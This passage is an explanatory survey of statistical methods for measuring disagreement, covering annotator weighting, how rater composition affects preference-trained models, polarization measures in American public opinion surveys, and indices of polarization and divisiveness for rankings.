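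The correction is right on average, but it can't show whether a particular gap is real. A permutation test, which shuffles the group labels, is more useful for that. Suppose four of five people in one group approve and one of five in the other, a gap of 60 points. There are 252 ways to divide these ten people into two labelled groups of five, and 52 of them give a gap at least as large, so chance would produce such a gap 21 percent of the time. If the figures were 16 of 20 and four of 20, the gap would still be 60 points, but only about one shuffle in 2,800 would produce a gap that large.

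When each person rates several responses, the analyst should shuffle group labels among people and keep each person's ratings together. Ratings should also stay together in the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeated resampling. The analyst draws people at random from each group, allowing repeats, until the new group is as large as the original, then recalculates the measure using all the ratings of the people drawn. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results give an interval.

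Resampling ratings instead of people can make the confidence interval far too narrow. If ten annotators each give 100 yes/no ratings, and each annotator always gives the same answer, the data contain only ten independent opinions. An analyst who treated the 1,000 ratings as independent would report a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for an approval rate near 50 percent, when the correct figure is about 16.

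Even a bootstrap over people can't compensate for a tiny group. If all five members approve, every resample will be unanimous too, so the bootstrap will show no uncertainty about the group. Yet if only 55 percent of the wider group approved, five people drawn at random from it would all approve about 5 percent of the time. The bootstrap also doesn't remove the upward bias in the squared gap. Five draws from five people nearly always include someone more than once, which adds more pairs of identical answers.

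### Weights and the effective sample size

Survey researchers often use weights to correct a sample that contains too few members of some group. This makes the average more representative but also more uncertain, because it depends heavily on a few people. The effective sample size shows how much information remains. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

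$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of person $i$, and the formula assumes that answers vary equally in all groups. Suppose five of 100 raters belong to a minority, and the analyst gives them half the total weight. Each of the five then has a weight of 0.1, and each of the other 95 has about 0.0053. The squared weights add up to 0.0526, so the effective sample size is 19. For an approval rate near 50 percent, the margin of error grows from about 10 points to about 22.

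Recruiting more members of the majority would hardly raise the effective sample size, which would stay below 20 even with 10,000 of them. Recruiting 45 more members of the minority instead would raise it to 131.

A researcher who can choose the sample has to decide which result should be most precise. The table gives the effective size of a sample of 100 people when the minority is 5 percent of the population.

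| Sample | Effective size with population weights | Effective size with equal group weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minority, 95 majority | 100 | 19 |
| 20 minority, 80 majority | 88 | 64 |
| 50 minority, 50 majority | 55 | 100 |

The sample with 20 minority members is a good compromise if the researcher wants both results. Weighting doesn't make the first sample reliable enough for comparing groups, since the minority's average still comes from five people.

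### Annotators with many ratings

Pooling all ratings weights each annotator by the number of ratings they gave. Suppose 95 annotators give ten ratings each and five give 500 each. The five supply 72 percent of the ratings. If those five reject 80 percent of the responses they rate and the others reject 20 percent, the pooled rejection rate is 63 percent, although the average annotator rejects only 23 percent. By the formula above, these 100 annotators provide about as much information as nine with equal numbers of ratings.

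Such annotators can also create a false difference between groups. If all five were over 40, the pooled data could suggest that older people are strict when only these five are. Dividing each rating's weight by the number of ratings its annotator gave solves this by giving every annotator the same total weight. Wu and colleagues apply the same principle to generated opinions. They average within each demographic group first, so a group doesn't gain influence when the language model produces more viewpoints for it.

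Weighting annotators equally also has a drawback. Someone who rated two responses counts as much as someone who rated 200, even though an average of two ratings is much noisier. Capping the number of ratings used from each person is a reasonable compromise. In the example, with a cap of 50 ratings per person, the five annotators would supply 21 percent of the data.

### Rater composition and trained models

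The same weights affect a model trained on the data. Suppose the 5 percent minority chooses response X over Y 80 percent of the time, and everyone else does so 20 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the pooled choices of a representative sample will score Y higher than X by $\ln(0.77/0.23)$, or about 1.2. If the two groups are weighted equally, it will score X and Y the same. The mix of annotators a developer recruits therefore sets the weights, even if the developer does not choose them explicitly.

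*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of raters matters. 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a language model's responses to gender-related prompts. Each participant rated five responses on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, so no one person's ratings could dominate the data.

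Ratings differed somewhat between women and men, liberals and conservatives, and Black and White participants. The abstract reports that men rated responses "18% less toxic" than women, but this figure is a difference in odds. If half of the women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45 percent of the men would agree. Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44 percent higher than White participants' odds, so if half of the White participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, about 59 percent of the Black participants would agree. Participants within each group also disagreed a lot, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

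Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven open models on feedback from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings for the groups they compared. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White instead of Black participants' ratings raised it by 0.046.

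These results are good evidence that the choice of raters can change a model's behaviour, though the effects were small. Fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. The results are much weaker evidence that one group's feedback produces a better model. GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness by its own standard, and Black participants might have preferred the models trained on their ratings. Two human experts broadly agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses, but that doesn't show how each group would have judged them.

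How the researchers handled disagreement had a larger effect than who gave the ratings. The table shows the reduction in toxicity for five ways of preparing the same data.

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | 0.039 |

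Ali and colleagues conclude that majority voting and consensus filtering suppress a useful signal in disagreement. But the five training sets differed in size. Each response had about three raters on average, so keeping every rating gave the model roughly three times as many labels as keeping one per response. Raters disagreed about some 85 percent of the responses, so the set with full agreement contained only a small part of the data. The weak result for consensus filtering may be largely due to having too few training examples.

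The comparison between the average and the majority rating is fairer, because both give each response a single label. The average did better, perhaps because it reflects how strongly the minority disagreed. If three people rate a response's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 but the average is 3. However, a method could make a model less toxic without bringing it any closer to what the dissenting raters wanted.

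Selecting a single winner can distort the data before any training begins. In the Malaysian study described earlier, Chua and colleagues compared the single most accepted response to each prompt with all the responses that at least two of three participants accepted. The response in the first position won on 57 of 107 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14. But the three reached majority acceptance on 79, 80 and 73 prompts, so they were almost equally acceptable. The first position's lead may come partly from how the analysis broke ties, since the second received more acceptances in total (220 to 212). Chua and colleagues didn't train a model, but a reward model trained on the winners would learn a preference that the participants hardly expressed.

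Separate reward models are one alternative to pooling. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. A single reward model predicted 46.9 percent of their choices, slightly worse than chance. When the researchers clustered the raters' preferences and trained a reward model for each cluster, accuracy rose to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

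Gopinadh and colleagues interpret this as a majority dominating two minorities, but their simulation had three groups of 20 raters each. It shows that one score cannot fit people who want opposite things, which would be true of groups of any size. To test the effect of size, they would have had to keep the preferences fixed and vary the group sizes, for example from 20, 20 and 20 to 50, 5 and 5.

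## Polarization in public opinion surveys

In a June 1995 poll, 86 percent of Americans agreed that Americans once had more in common and shared more values. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, checked whether Americans' opinions had really moved apart, using two decades of answers to the General Social Survey (GSS) and the National Election Survey, now called the American National Election Studies (ANES). Both surveys ask national samples many of the same questions every few years. The study covered only social issues such as abortion, race, gender roles and crime, because few observers saw growing division over economic or foreign policy.

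### Four senses of polarization

DiMaggio and colleagues distinguished four kinds of polarization and chose statistics for each.

| Sense | What happens when it grows | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Answers move farther apart | Variance |
| Two peaks | People leave the middle for two separate positions | Kurtosis |
| Linked opinions | One answer predicts more of a person's other answers | Cronbach's alpha |
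| Division between groups | Groups move apart while each becomes more united | Gap between group averages, and kurtosis within each group |

Kurtosis is positive when answers concentrate around one value and falls to −2 when they split evenly between two. A lower value can reflect a weakening consensus rather than a split, since answers spread evenly over five ratings have a kurtosis of −1.3.

Cronbach's alpha is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. For $k$ questions, let $\sigma_i^2$ be the variance of the answers to question $i$ and $\sigma_T^2$ the variance of people's total scores. Then

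$$\alpha=\frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_T^2}\right)$$

Alpha is 0 when answers to different questions are unrelated, and 1 when each person gives the same answer to every question.

To show why links between opinions matter, DiMaggio and colleagues imagine a country where everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks the side by coin toss. Each issue splits the country as sharply as possible. But two people who disagree about abortion are as likely as not to agree about gun control, so nobody could build a movement around more than one issue. DiMaggio and colleagues expect gridlock there, but not civil strife.

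### American opinion from the 1970s to the 1990s

Most social attitudes had not polarized. Americans had become more united in supporting racial integration, women's participation in public life and tough treatment of crime. Their feelings toward poor people had polarized somewhat, in both spread and kurtosis.

Abortion was the only issue that polarized in each of the first three senses. The GSS asks about seven circumstances in which a woman might want a legal abortion, and DiMaggio and colleagues added up the answers. The variance of the total rose from 5.19 in 1977 to 5.96 in 1994. It would be 5.25 if respondents were spread evenly over the eight possible totals, and 12.25 if they were split evenly between the lowest and highest totals.

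The increases in spread and in linked opinions are not independent findings, because the variance of a total score rises when answers to its questions become more correlated. Suppose half of all respondents say yes to each of the seven questions. If their answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 7 × 0.25 = 1.75. If the same half says yes every time, the variance is 12.25, although each question is still evenly split. Some of the growing spread on abortion may therefore come from the growth in linked opinions, in which case reporting both increases counts the same change twice.

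Differences between most social groups had shrunk. College graduates and people with a high school education or less converged on nine of 18 measures, and religious conservatives and liberals converged on eight of ten. In roughly 120 comparisons between groups other than the parties, DiMaggio and colleagues found that 46 gaps narrowed significantly and three widened. Their lenient significance threshold of 10 percent would produce about 12 such trends by chance, so the overall convergence is convincing even if some of the individual trends are not.

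Democrats and Republicans moved apart on ten of 18 measures. On most issues both parties' supporters moved in the same direction at different speeds, but on abortion they moved in opposite directions. Republicans opposed abortion less than Democrats did in the 1970s, but this reversed in the mid-1980s. Republicans also became more divided among themselves over abortion, and DiMaggio and colleagues think such internal division makes it harder for a party to mobilize around an issue.

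### Fiorina and Abramowitz on the same electorate

The political scientist Morris Fiorina argued in his 2004 book *Culture War?* that the American public was still mostly moderate. He attributed polarization to a "political class" of elected officials and a small group of activists. *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013) disputes that claim. In *Is Polarization a Myth?* (2008), Abramowitz and Saunders tested Fiorina's view using answers on seven issues from the American National Election Studies (ANES). They counted each person's liberal and conservative positions and subtracted the smaller count from the larger. The share of people with a difference of four or more rose from 24 percent in the 1980s to 33 percent in 2002–2004. The average correlation between people's positions on different issues rose from 0.20 to 0.32.

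Fiorina, Abrams and Pope replied in *Polarization in the American Public* by examining the issues one at a time. Between 1984 and 2004, the spread of answers tended to shrink slightly. Opinion moved left on health insurance and public services, moved right on aid to Black Americans and military spending, and hardly changed on abortion. The share of people in the middle fell while both sides grew on only one issue, whether the government should guarantee jobs and a good standard of living, and the drop was just two percentage points.

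Both findings can be true, because the seven-issue index depends on how consistently each person takes the same side across issues. If everyone chose a side on each issue by coin toss, 12.5 percent would have a difference of at least four between their numbers of liberal and conservative answers. If half the population were liberal on every issue and the other half conservative on every issue, 100 percent would. Each issue would split 50 to 50 in both cases. Fiorina and colleagues looked for spread and two peaks in opinions on each issue, while Abramowitz and Saunders measured how opinions on different issues were linked.

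Baldassarri and Gelman (2008) also attribute the disagreement to different definitions of polarization. Scholars who require opinions to diverge on many issues conclude that the public is not polarized, while those who look for broad ideological or partisan divisions conclude that it is.

Fiorina and colleagues also object to the way Abramowitz and Saunders recoded the answers. Anyone even slightly left of centre counted as liberal, and anyone who declined to answer most of the questions counted as moderate. The second choice matters because fewer people declined in later years. On health insurance, the share choosing the exact middle did not change between 1984 and 2004, but the share of moderates fell by nine points if people without an opinion are included. Counting them as moderates could explain some of the rise in the index but little of the rise in correlation. If a tenth of people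 had skipped each question at random in the 1980s and nobody did later, the average correlation would have risen only from 0.20 to about 0.22.

Researchers also disputed how many people had polarized. On an 11-point scale built from 16 issues in 2004, the most and least politically engaged Americans had nearly the same average score, but the standard deviation was 2.8 for the most engaged and 1.5 for the least. The most engaged made up 37 percent of respondents and close to half of voters, far more than a small group of activists. Fiorina and colleagues reply that even committed partisans often reject their party's position. In 2004, 41 percent of strong Republicans thought abortion should be legal always or whenever there was a clear need. Two decades after *Culture War?* appeared, Fiorina (2024) was still contesting what he calls the conventional wisdom.

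Any count of moderates also depends on where the researcher places the centre. *A Flexible Measure of Voter Polarization* (Ginzburg, 2025) uses an ANES question that asks people to place themselves between 0 (left) and 10 (right). From 2008 to 2012, the share at 4 to 6 rose from 48.4 to 50.4 percent and the variance fell slightly, which suggests a small decline in polarization. Ginzburg's measure lets the researcher choose any dividing point and rises as people on either side move away from it. Over the same period, this measure fell for every dividing point left of 5 and rose for every point right of 5, two opposite changes that can't be seen in the overall figures.

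### Disagreement across several issues

Suppose 100 people answer two yes/no questions and split 50 to 50 on each. The table shows three ways their answers to the two questions could be related.

| Yes to both | Yes to first only | Yes to second only | No to both | Correlation | Largest eigenvalue | Share on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 80% |
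| 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 2.0 | 100% |

In every row, two people drawn at random disagree on an average of one question out of two. When the answers to the two questions are unrelated, half of all pairs disagree on one question and agree on the other. When the answers match perfectly, each pair agrees on both questions or neither.

Pattison captures this difference with the covariance matrix, which lists the variance of each question and the covariance of each pair of questions. If yes is 1 and no is −1, both variances are 1, and the matrix for a correlation of $r$ is

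$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&r\\r&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, is the greatest variance that a weighted sum of each person's answers can have when the squared weights sum to 1. Here, when $r$ is positive, equal weights of $1/\sqrt2$ maximize the variance, giving $(1+1+2r)/2$, or $1+r$.

Pattison uses $\lambda_1$ as the index of polarization and splits it into two factors:

$$\lambda_1=\text{total variance}\times\frac{\lambda_1}{\text{total variance}}$$

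The total variance, which is 2 in every row of the table, is the sum of the variances of the individual questions. The second factor is the share of that variance along one dimension. The index can therefore rise because people disagree more in general, or because more of their disagreement is along one dimension.

The share depends on more than correlation. If everyone agreed on the second question, all the disagreement would lie on one dimension, and the share would be 100 percent even though the opinions would not be linked. The eigenvalue would be 1, the same as when people split evenly on two unrelated questions.

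A high eigenvalue doesn't prove that people form two camps either. Pattison argues that as variance grows on a scale with fixed ends, answers must cluster at the extremes. This is true near the maximum variance, but an even spread over five answers from −1 to 1 has a variance of 0.50, almost the same as a 15–85 split between the two ends (0.51).

### Results from the General Social Survey

Pattison applied the index to eight topics in the GSS over the past three decades, using a separate covariance matrix for each topic. Polarization rose on abortion, affirmative action, government spending, police and justice, sex and birth control, and welfare. Polarization on free speech fell through the 1990s and 2000s, jumped after the 2008 financial crisis, and fell again during the COVID-19 pandemic. Polarization on race stayed flat until a large spike in the early 2020s.

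On most topics, the index rose because total variance grew, and the share of that variance on one dimension sometimes fell, as it did for police and justice. The clearest exception was race, where a rise in that share explains the whole spike. On abortion, total variance rose until about 2010 and then fell sharply, so any later increase in the index must have come from disagreement concentrating on one dimension.

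Pattison also separated changes within the parties from changes between them. Changes within parties account for all of the trend on affirmative action, free speech, and police and justice, while changes between parties account for all of it on race and welfare. The increase in spending polarization during the pandemic also came from differences between the parties, although earlier swings came from within them. Demographic traits such as gender, race and geography generally explain very little, but education and religion explain a large part of the increase on abortion.

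This method separates the within-party and between-party parts differently from the variance split described earlier, and it can make party differences look smaller. The within-party part is the average of the parties' own largest eigenvalues, and the between-party part is the remainder.

Suppose two equal parties answer two questions on a scale from −1 to 1. Members of the first party split evenly between −1 and 1 on question one, and all choose 1 on question two. The second party has the same pattern with the questions swapped. The largest eigenvalue is 1 for each party and for the whole population, so the between-party part is zero. Yet the party averages differ by one point on both questions, and a third of the total variance is between the parties.

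This happens when the parties are internally divided over different questions within a topic, and the reduction can even make the between-party part negative. Pattison acknowledges this property. A small between-party part therefore doesn't necessarily show that the parties agree. The November 2025 version of the paper gives no standard errors, so short spikes may partly reflect sampling error.

### Two camps across 14 issues

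Young and colleagues measured polarization across 14 ANES questions on social issues, economic policy and inequality between Black and white Americans. They reduced the answers to three dimensions, used k-means to divide people into two camps, and then returned to the original answers, rescaled from 0 to 1, to calculate three quantities:

- **Separation** is the distance between the two camps' average answers, averaged over the issues.
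- **Cohesion** depends on how far people are from their own camp's average. The paper reports this distance as "dispersion", so a lower figure means a more cohesive camp.
- **Equality of size** is 1 when the camps are equal, about 0.88 when they split 70 to 30, and 0.47 when they split 90 to 10.

Between 1988 and 2024, separation in the United States rose from 0.22 to 0.36, while cohesion and equality of size hardly changed. On a five-point scale, the gap between the camps' averages grew from about 0.9 points to about 1.4. Nearly all the increase came between 2008 and 2020, after which separation fell slightly. The left-leaning camp moved further left, while the right-leaning camp barely moved. In 1988 the two camps had almost the same average position on abortion, but by 2024 it was among the issues that divided them most.

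A change of this size could be hard to see in the answers to any one question. A gap of $\Delta$ between two equal camps adds $\Delta^2/4$ to the variance of answers on an issue. A rise in the gap from 0.22 to 0.36 therefore adds only about 0.02, whereas answers spread evenly over five options have a variance of 0.125 on this scale.

The change in separation over time is better evidence of polarization than the level in any one year, because k-means would give a separation of 0.5 even for the unrelated answers in the two-question table.

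Young and colleagues compared 247 national samples from 105 countries, collected between 1999 and 2022. Within countries, separation between camps rose slightly over time, but disagreement within camps also rose, so they found no clear global increase in polarization. Camps that were farther apart also tended to be less cohesive and less equal in size.

Less developed countries typically had a large culturally conservative camp and a small liberal one. In more developed countries the camps were closer in size, and in the most developed the liberal camp was usually larger. In a smaller set of 57 countries, ethnic fractionalization (the chance that two random people belong to different ethnic groups) accounted for 21 percent of the variance in separation between the camps. Wealth inequality was associated with less cohesive camps. None of the 14 national characteristics tested was associated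 with greater polarization in all three respects, and the correlations do not show what causes polarization.

Cultural questions divided the camps most, especially those on homosexuality and abortion. The choice of questions may have contributed to this result. Six of the 14 were about whether something such as divorce or euthanasia could be justified, all answered on the same ten-point scale. Answers to similar questions tend to correlate, and k-means tends to divide people according to the largest group of correlated answers.

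### Comparing the two studies

| | Pattison | Young and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| US survey | GSS | ANES |
| Questions | Eight topics, analysed separately | 14 issues, analysed together |
| Measure | Largest eigenvalue | Separation, cohesion and equality of size of two camps |
| When polarization rose | From the 1990s, on most topics | Mainly 2008 to 2020 |
| Main change | More disagreement within topics | Two camps farther apart on all 14 issues |

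Both studies find that Americans have become more polarized on policy issues, and their measures respond to some of the same changes. If the answers in the two-question table are coded 0 and 1, the separation between the k-means camps would be 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, so it rises with the correlation, as the eigenvalue does. Both measures also rise when people disagree more on each question while the correlations stay the same.

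Young and colleagues' findings on linked opinions appear to conflict with Pattison's mostly because the two studies define linked opinions differently. Young and colleagues found that restrictive views on abortion increasingly went with right-leaning views on other subjects. Pattison's abortion matrix contains only questions about abortion, so it cannot show a new link between abortion and health insurance. His finding that most growth came from general disagreement applies within topics, and a combined analysis of all eight topics might give a different result.

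The studies' disagreement about party also comes partly from different definitions. Young and colleagues found that the average positions of Democrats and Republicans moved apart between 2008 and 2020, while Pattison measured how much of the change in his index came from such differences. The gap between the parties can grow and still be a small part of a much larger total.

The difference in timing could come from the data or the measure. The surveys ask different questions, and three of Pattison's eight topics (free speech, police and justice, and sex and birth control) have no clear counterpart among the 14 ANES issues. Applying both measures to both surveys would help separate these explanations, but neither paper does so.

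Young and colleagues found that separation was roughly flat from 1988 to 2008, which supports Fiorina's reading of that period, and then rose for more than a decade. Abramowitz and Saunders found that correlations had already risen by 2004, but they used a different set of issues, which included military spending and whether people called themselves liberal or conservative.

### Wording, missing questions and numerical codes

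A trend can appear because a survey changes its wording. In 1980, the ANES question on government help for minorities included the phrase "even if it means giving them preferential treatment", which later surveys dropped. The ANES also changed the two middle answers to its abortion question that year. Young and colleagues avoid the change to the abortion question by using data from 1988 onward.

What a question measures can change even when its wording stays the same. Pattison's free speech topic includes a GSS question about whether a man who "admits that he is a homosexual" should be allowed to teach at a college. Changes in the answers may reflect attitudes toward gay people more than attitudes toward free speech.

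Long-running questions are also not representative of all issues. DiMaggio and colleagues point out that surveys tend to drop questions once people agree on them, which makes the remaining questions look more divisive. But surveys can also be slow to add newly contested issues, which hides growing division. The GSS, for example, has no long-running questions on immigration, so Pattison could not include that issue. DiMaggio and colleagues doubt that the two biases affect their conclusions, since the biases work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal in size.

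All these studies also turn ordered answers into numbers, usually with equal steps. The ANES abortion question offers four answers: never legal; legal only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life; legal whenever there is a clear need; and always legal. Young and colleagues space these answers equally, while Abramowitz and Saunders combine the two most restrictive ones. If half the public chose "never" and the other half chose the second answer, Young and colleagues' coding would show disagreement, but Abramowitz and Saunders' would show none.

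Equal steps between answers also give yes/no questions extra influence in Pattison's index. A yes/no question that divides people evenly has a variance of 1, because every answer lies at one end of the scale or the other. If the same question offered four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, and people were spread evenly across them, the variance would be 0.56. Pattison plans to test other ways of coding the answers. Young and colleagues accept that their equal steps can be challenged, but consider them reasonable for the data available.

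## What rankings and pairwise choices can reveal about disagreement

Rankings and pairwise choices don't require a researcher to turn answers into numbers, because people only say which option they prefer. But very different populations can produce the same totals. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two populations that each rank three options. Suppose the options are AI responses *a*, *b* and *c*.

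- In the **mixed population**, all six possible rankings are equally common.
- In the **split population**, half the people rank the responses *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half rank them *c*, *b*, *a*.

In both populations, half the people prefer *a* to *b*, half prefer *a* to *c*, and half prefer *b* to *c*. A developer who collected pairwise choices and added them up could not tell the populations apart, even with a million participants. Yet only the split population has two opposed camps, and it is the only one in which everyone ranks *b* in the middle.

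### The agreement index

Let $p_{xy}$ be the share of people who prefer option $x$ to option $y$. The margin of victory between the two is $|p_{xy}-p_{yx}|$, and the agreement index is the average margin over all pairs of the $m$ options:

$$A=\frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}}\sum_{\{x,y\}}|p_{xy}-p_{yx}|$$

The index is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking and 0 when every pair is tied. If 90 of 100 people rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c* and the other 10 rank them *c*, *b*, *a*, every margin is 0.8, so the index is 0.8. The index is 0 in the mixed and split populations.

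In 2015, Can, Ozkes and Storcken, in *Measuring polarization in preferences*, argued that $1-A$ measures polarization. Their reasoning starts with two options, where a population is most polarized when it splits evenly and least polarized when everyone agrees. With more options, they add up the antagonism over all the pairs. They proved that no other measure satisfies a certain set of conditions, and their follow-up paper, *Generalized Measures of Polarization in Preferences* (2017), reduced these to two:

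- **Regularity.** The score runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 when everyone has the same ranking and 1 when two equal halves have exactly opposite rankings.
- **Additivity.** Suppose two populations merge, and there is no pair of options on which their majorities favour opposite sides. The merged score is then the average of the two original scores, weighted by population size.

These conditions still allow some pairs of options to count more than others. If all pairs count equally, the only measure left is $1-A$.

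To illustrate additivity, suppose 10 people prefer X to Y by 8 to 2, and 30 others prefer X to Y by 18 to 12. The values of $1-A$ are 0.4 and 0.8. Together, the 40 people prefer X by 26 to 14, which gives 0.7, the weighted average of the two values. Pairwise disagreement is not additive. If we double it so that an even split scores 1, the merged population scores 0.91, while the weighted average is 0.88. If the 30 people had instead preferred Y by 18 to 12, the merged population would be tied and $1-A$ would rise to 1. Additivity doesn't apply to that case, because merging groups with opposite majorities should raise polarization.

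Together with regularity, the seemingly harmless additivity condition implies that the mixed population is as polarized as the split one. The mixed population can be divided into three smaller ones, each with two equal halves that hold opposite rankings (*abc* and *cba*, *acb* and *bca*, *bac* and *cab*). By regularity, each of the three scores 1. Every pair of alternatives is tied in all three, so no two of them have opposing majorities, and by additivity the whole mixed population must also score 1. Anyone who thinks the mixed population is less polarized than the split one has to reject either regularity or additivity.

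In *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections*, Faliszewski, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2023) distinguish polarization, where there are two opposing camps with few people in between, from diversity, where there is a spectrum of opinions. Since $1-A$ reaches its maximum in both populations, they conclude that it measures disagreement but cannot show which kind.

The pair-by-pair view makes sense if each pair is a separate decision. In either population, a committee choosing between *a* and *b* today and between *b* and *c* next month would face an even split both times. But camps consist of people who stay on the same side from one question to the next, and $1-A$ contains no information about that. DiMaggio and colleagues made a similar point about the imaginary country where everyone picks sides by coin toss. Faliszewski and colleagues' distinction is more useful for finding camps.

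### Separate indices for diversity and polarization

Faliszewski and colleagues' indices use the swap distance between two rankings, which is the number of pairs of items that the rankings put in opposite orders. For example, *abc* is at distance 1 from *acb* and 3 from *cba*.

Now choose $k$ rankings to represent a population of $n$ people, and measure the distance from each person's ranking to the nearest representative. Let $\kappa_k$ be the smallest total distance that any choice of $k$ representatives can achieve. If a population consists of two opposed camps, one representative fits it badly and two fit it perfectly, so the polarization index is the improvement from the second representative:

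$$P=\frac{2(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)}{n\binom{m}{2}}$$

In the split population of six people, the total distance to the best single representative is 9. With two representatives, one for each camp, the total is 0, so $P$ is 2 × 9/18 = 1. In the mixed population, the total distance to the best single representative is also 9. The best two representatives are opposite rankings. They match two people exactly, and each of the other four people is at a distance of 1 from the nearer one, for a total of 4. $P$ is therefore 2 × (9 − 4)/18 = 0.56.

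In a diverse population, extra representatives help only gradually. The diversity index adds up the distances for every number of representatives, with less weight on the later ones:

$$D=\frac{\kappa_1+\kappa_2/2+\kappa_3/3+\cdots}{n\binom{m}{2}}$$

This gives 0.71 for the mixed population and 0.50 for the split one.

Both indices are hard to interpret without a point of comparison. A polarization score of 0.56 is high for a population with no camps, but it arises because three responses can be ranked in only six ways, so everyone's ranking is fairly close to one of the two representatives. A population containing every ranking equally often scores 0.23 with eight options and about 0.02 with 500. Researchers should therefore not compare scores from studies with different numbers of options. The diversity index also has no agreed form. *Diversity of Structured Domains via k-Kemeny Scores*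 (2025) notes that the choice of weights and scaling isn't obvious, and that earlier papers chose differently.

A population divided into camps can also have a low polarization score. If a third of people rank the responses *abc*, a third *bca* and a third *cab*, $P$ is 0.44, lower than in the mixed population. Faliszewski and colleagues call a division into several camps "fragmentation", and their polarization index isn't designed to detect it.

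Finding the best representatives is computationally hard when there are many options. This is rarely an obstacle for AI responses, because three responses have only six possible rankings and four have 24, so a computer can try every combination.

### Rank variance and divisiveness

Besides measuring overall disagreement, a developer may want to know which response divides people. Rank variance measures this as the variance of the positions people give to one response. In the mixed population, equal numbers of people rank *a* first, second and third, so its rank variance is 2/3. In the split population, half the people rank *a* first and half rank it last, so its rank variance is 1.

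Divisiveness compares people who prefer a response to some alternative with people who don't. Let $B$ be the average number of other responses that people rank below *a*, also known as the Borda score of *a*. For each alternative $x$, we calculate $B$ separately for those who prefer *a* to $x$ and those who prefer $x$ to *a*, then average the gaps:

$$\text{Div}(a)=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{x\neq a}\left|B(a\mid a\succ x)-B(a\mid x\succ a)\right|$$

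In the mixed population, the people who prefer *a* to *b* have the rankings *abc*, *acb* and *cab*. They place two, two and one responses below *a*, an average of 1.67. Those who prefer *b* to *a* have the rankings *bac*, *bca* and *cba*, and place an average of 0.33 responses below *a*. The gap between the two averages is 1.33, and comparing *a* with *c* gives the same result. In the split population, one side places both other responses below *a* and the other side places neither below it, so the gap is 2.

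| Measure | Mixed population | Split population |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement ($1-A$) | 1 | 1 |
| Polarization index | 0.56 | 1 |
| Diversity index | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Rank variance of *a* | 0.67 | 1 |
| Divisiveness of *a* | 1.33 | 2 |
| Rank variance of *b* | 0.67 | 0 |
| Divisiveness of *b* | 1.33 | 0 |

The last two rows are the most useful for a developer. In the split population, *b* ties with both other responses, even though everyone ranks it in the same position.

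A positive divisiveness score isn't evidence of camps, since the mixed population has one too. People who prefer *a* to *b* will usually rank *a* higher overall than other people do, because putting *a* above *b* already moves it up one place. The score needs to be compared with the score unstructured rankings would give, which is 1.33 for three responses, just as camps found by a clustering algorithm need to be compared with a baseline.

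### Small minorities and even splits

Ouaguenouni and colleagues calculate both measures for an option *a* among 15 options, with the others in random order.

| Position of *a* | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Every position equally common | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| First for 50%, last for 50% | 49.0 | 14 |
| First for 5%, last for 95% | 9.3 | 14 |
| First for 19%, last for 19%, eighth for 62% | 18.7 | 5.3 |

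Divisiveness is as high for a 5 percent minority as for an even split. In both cases one side ranks *a* above all 14 other options and the other side ranks it below all of them, and the formula ignores the size of each side. Rank variance takes size into account, so it falls from 49 for the even split to 9.3 for the 5 percent minority. Neither measure distinguishes the first row from the last, although most people in the last row agree that *a* belongs in the middle.

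A single dissenter can give an option the highest possible divisiveness score. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ten people rank six options. Nine of them put *b* first and *c* last, and one does the reverse. Both options score 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they would still score 1 if the majority grew from nine people to 999. Another option, which half the people rank second and the other half fifth, scores only 0.49. One annotator who misread the instructions and ranked the responses from worst to best could therefore make a nearly unanimous favourite look as divisive as possible.

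Colley and colleagues offer a version that accounts for the size of each side. It multiplies each gap by $(4p(1-p))^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the share of people on one side and the researcher chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When $\alpha$ is 0, size has no effect. When $\alpha$ is 1, the multiplier is 1 for an even split and 0.19 for a 5 percent minority.

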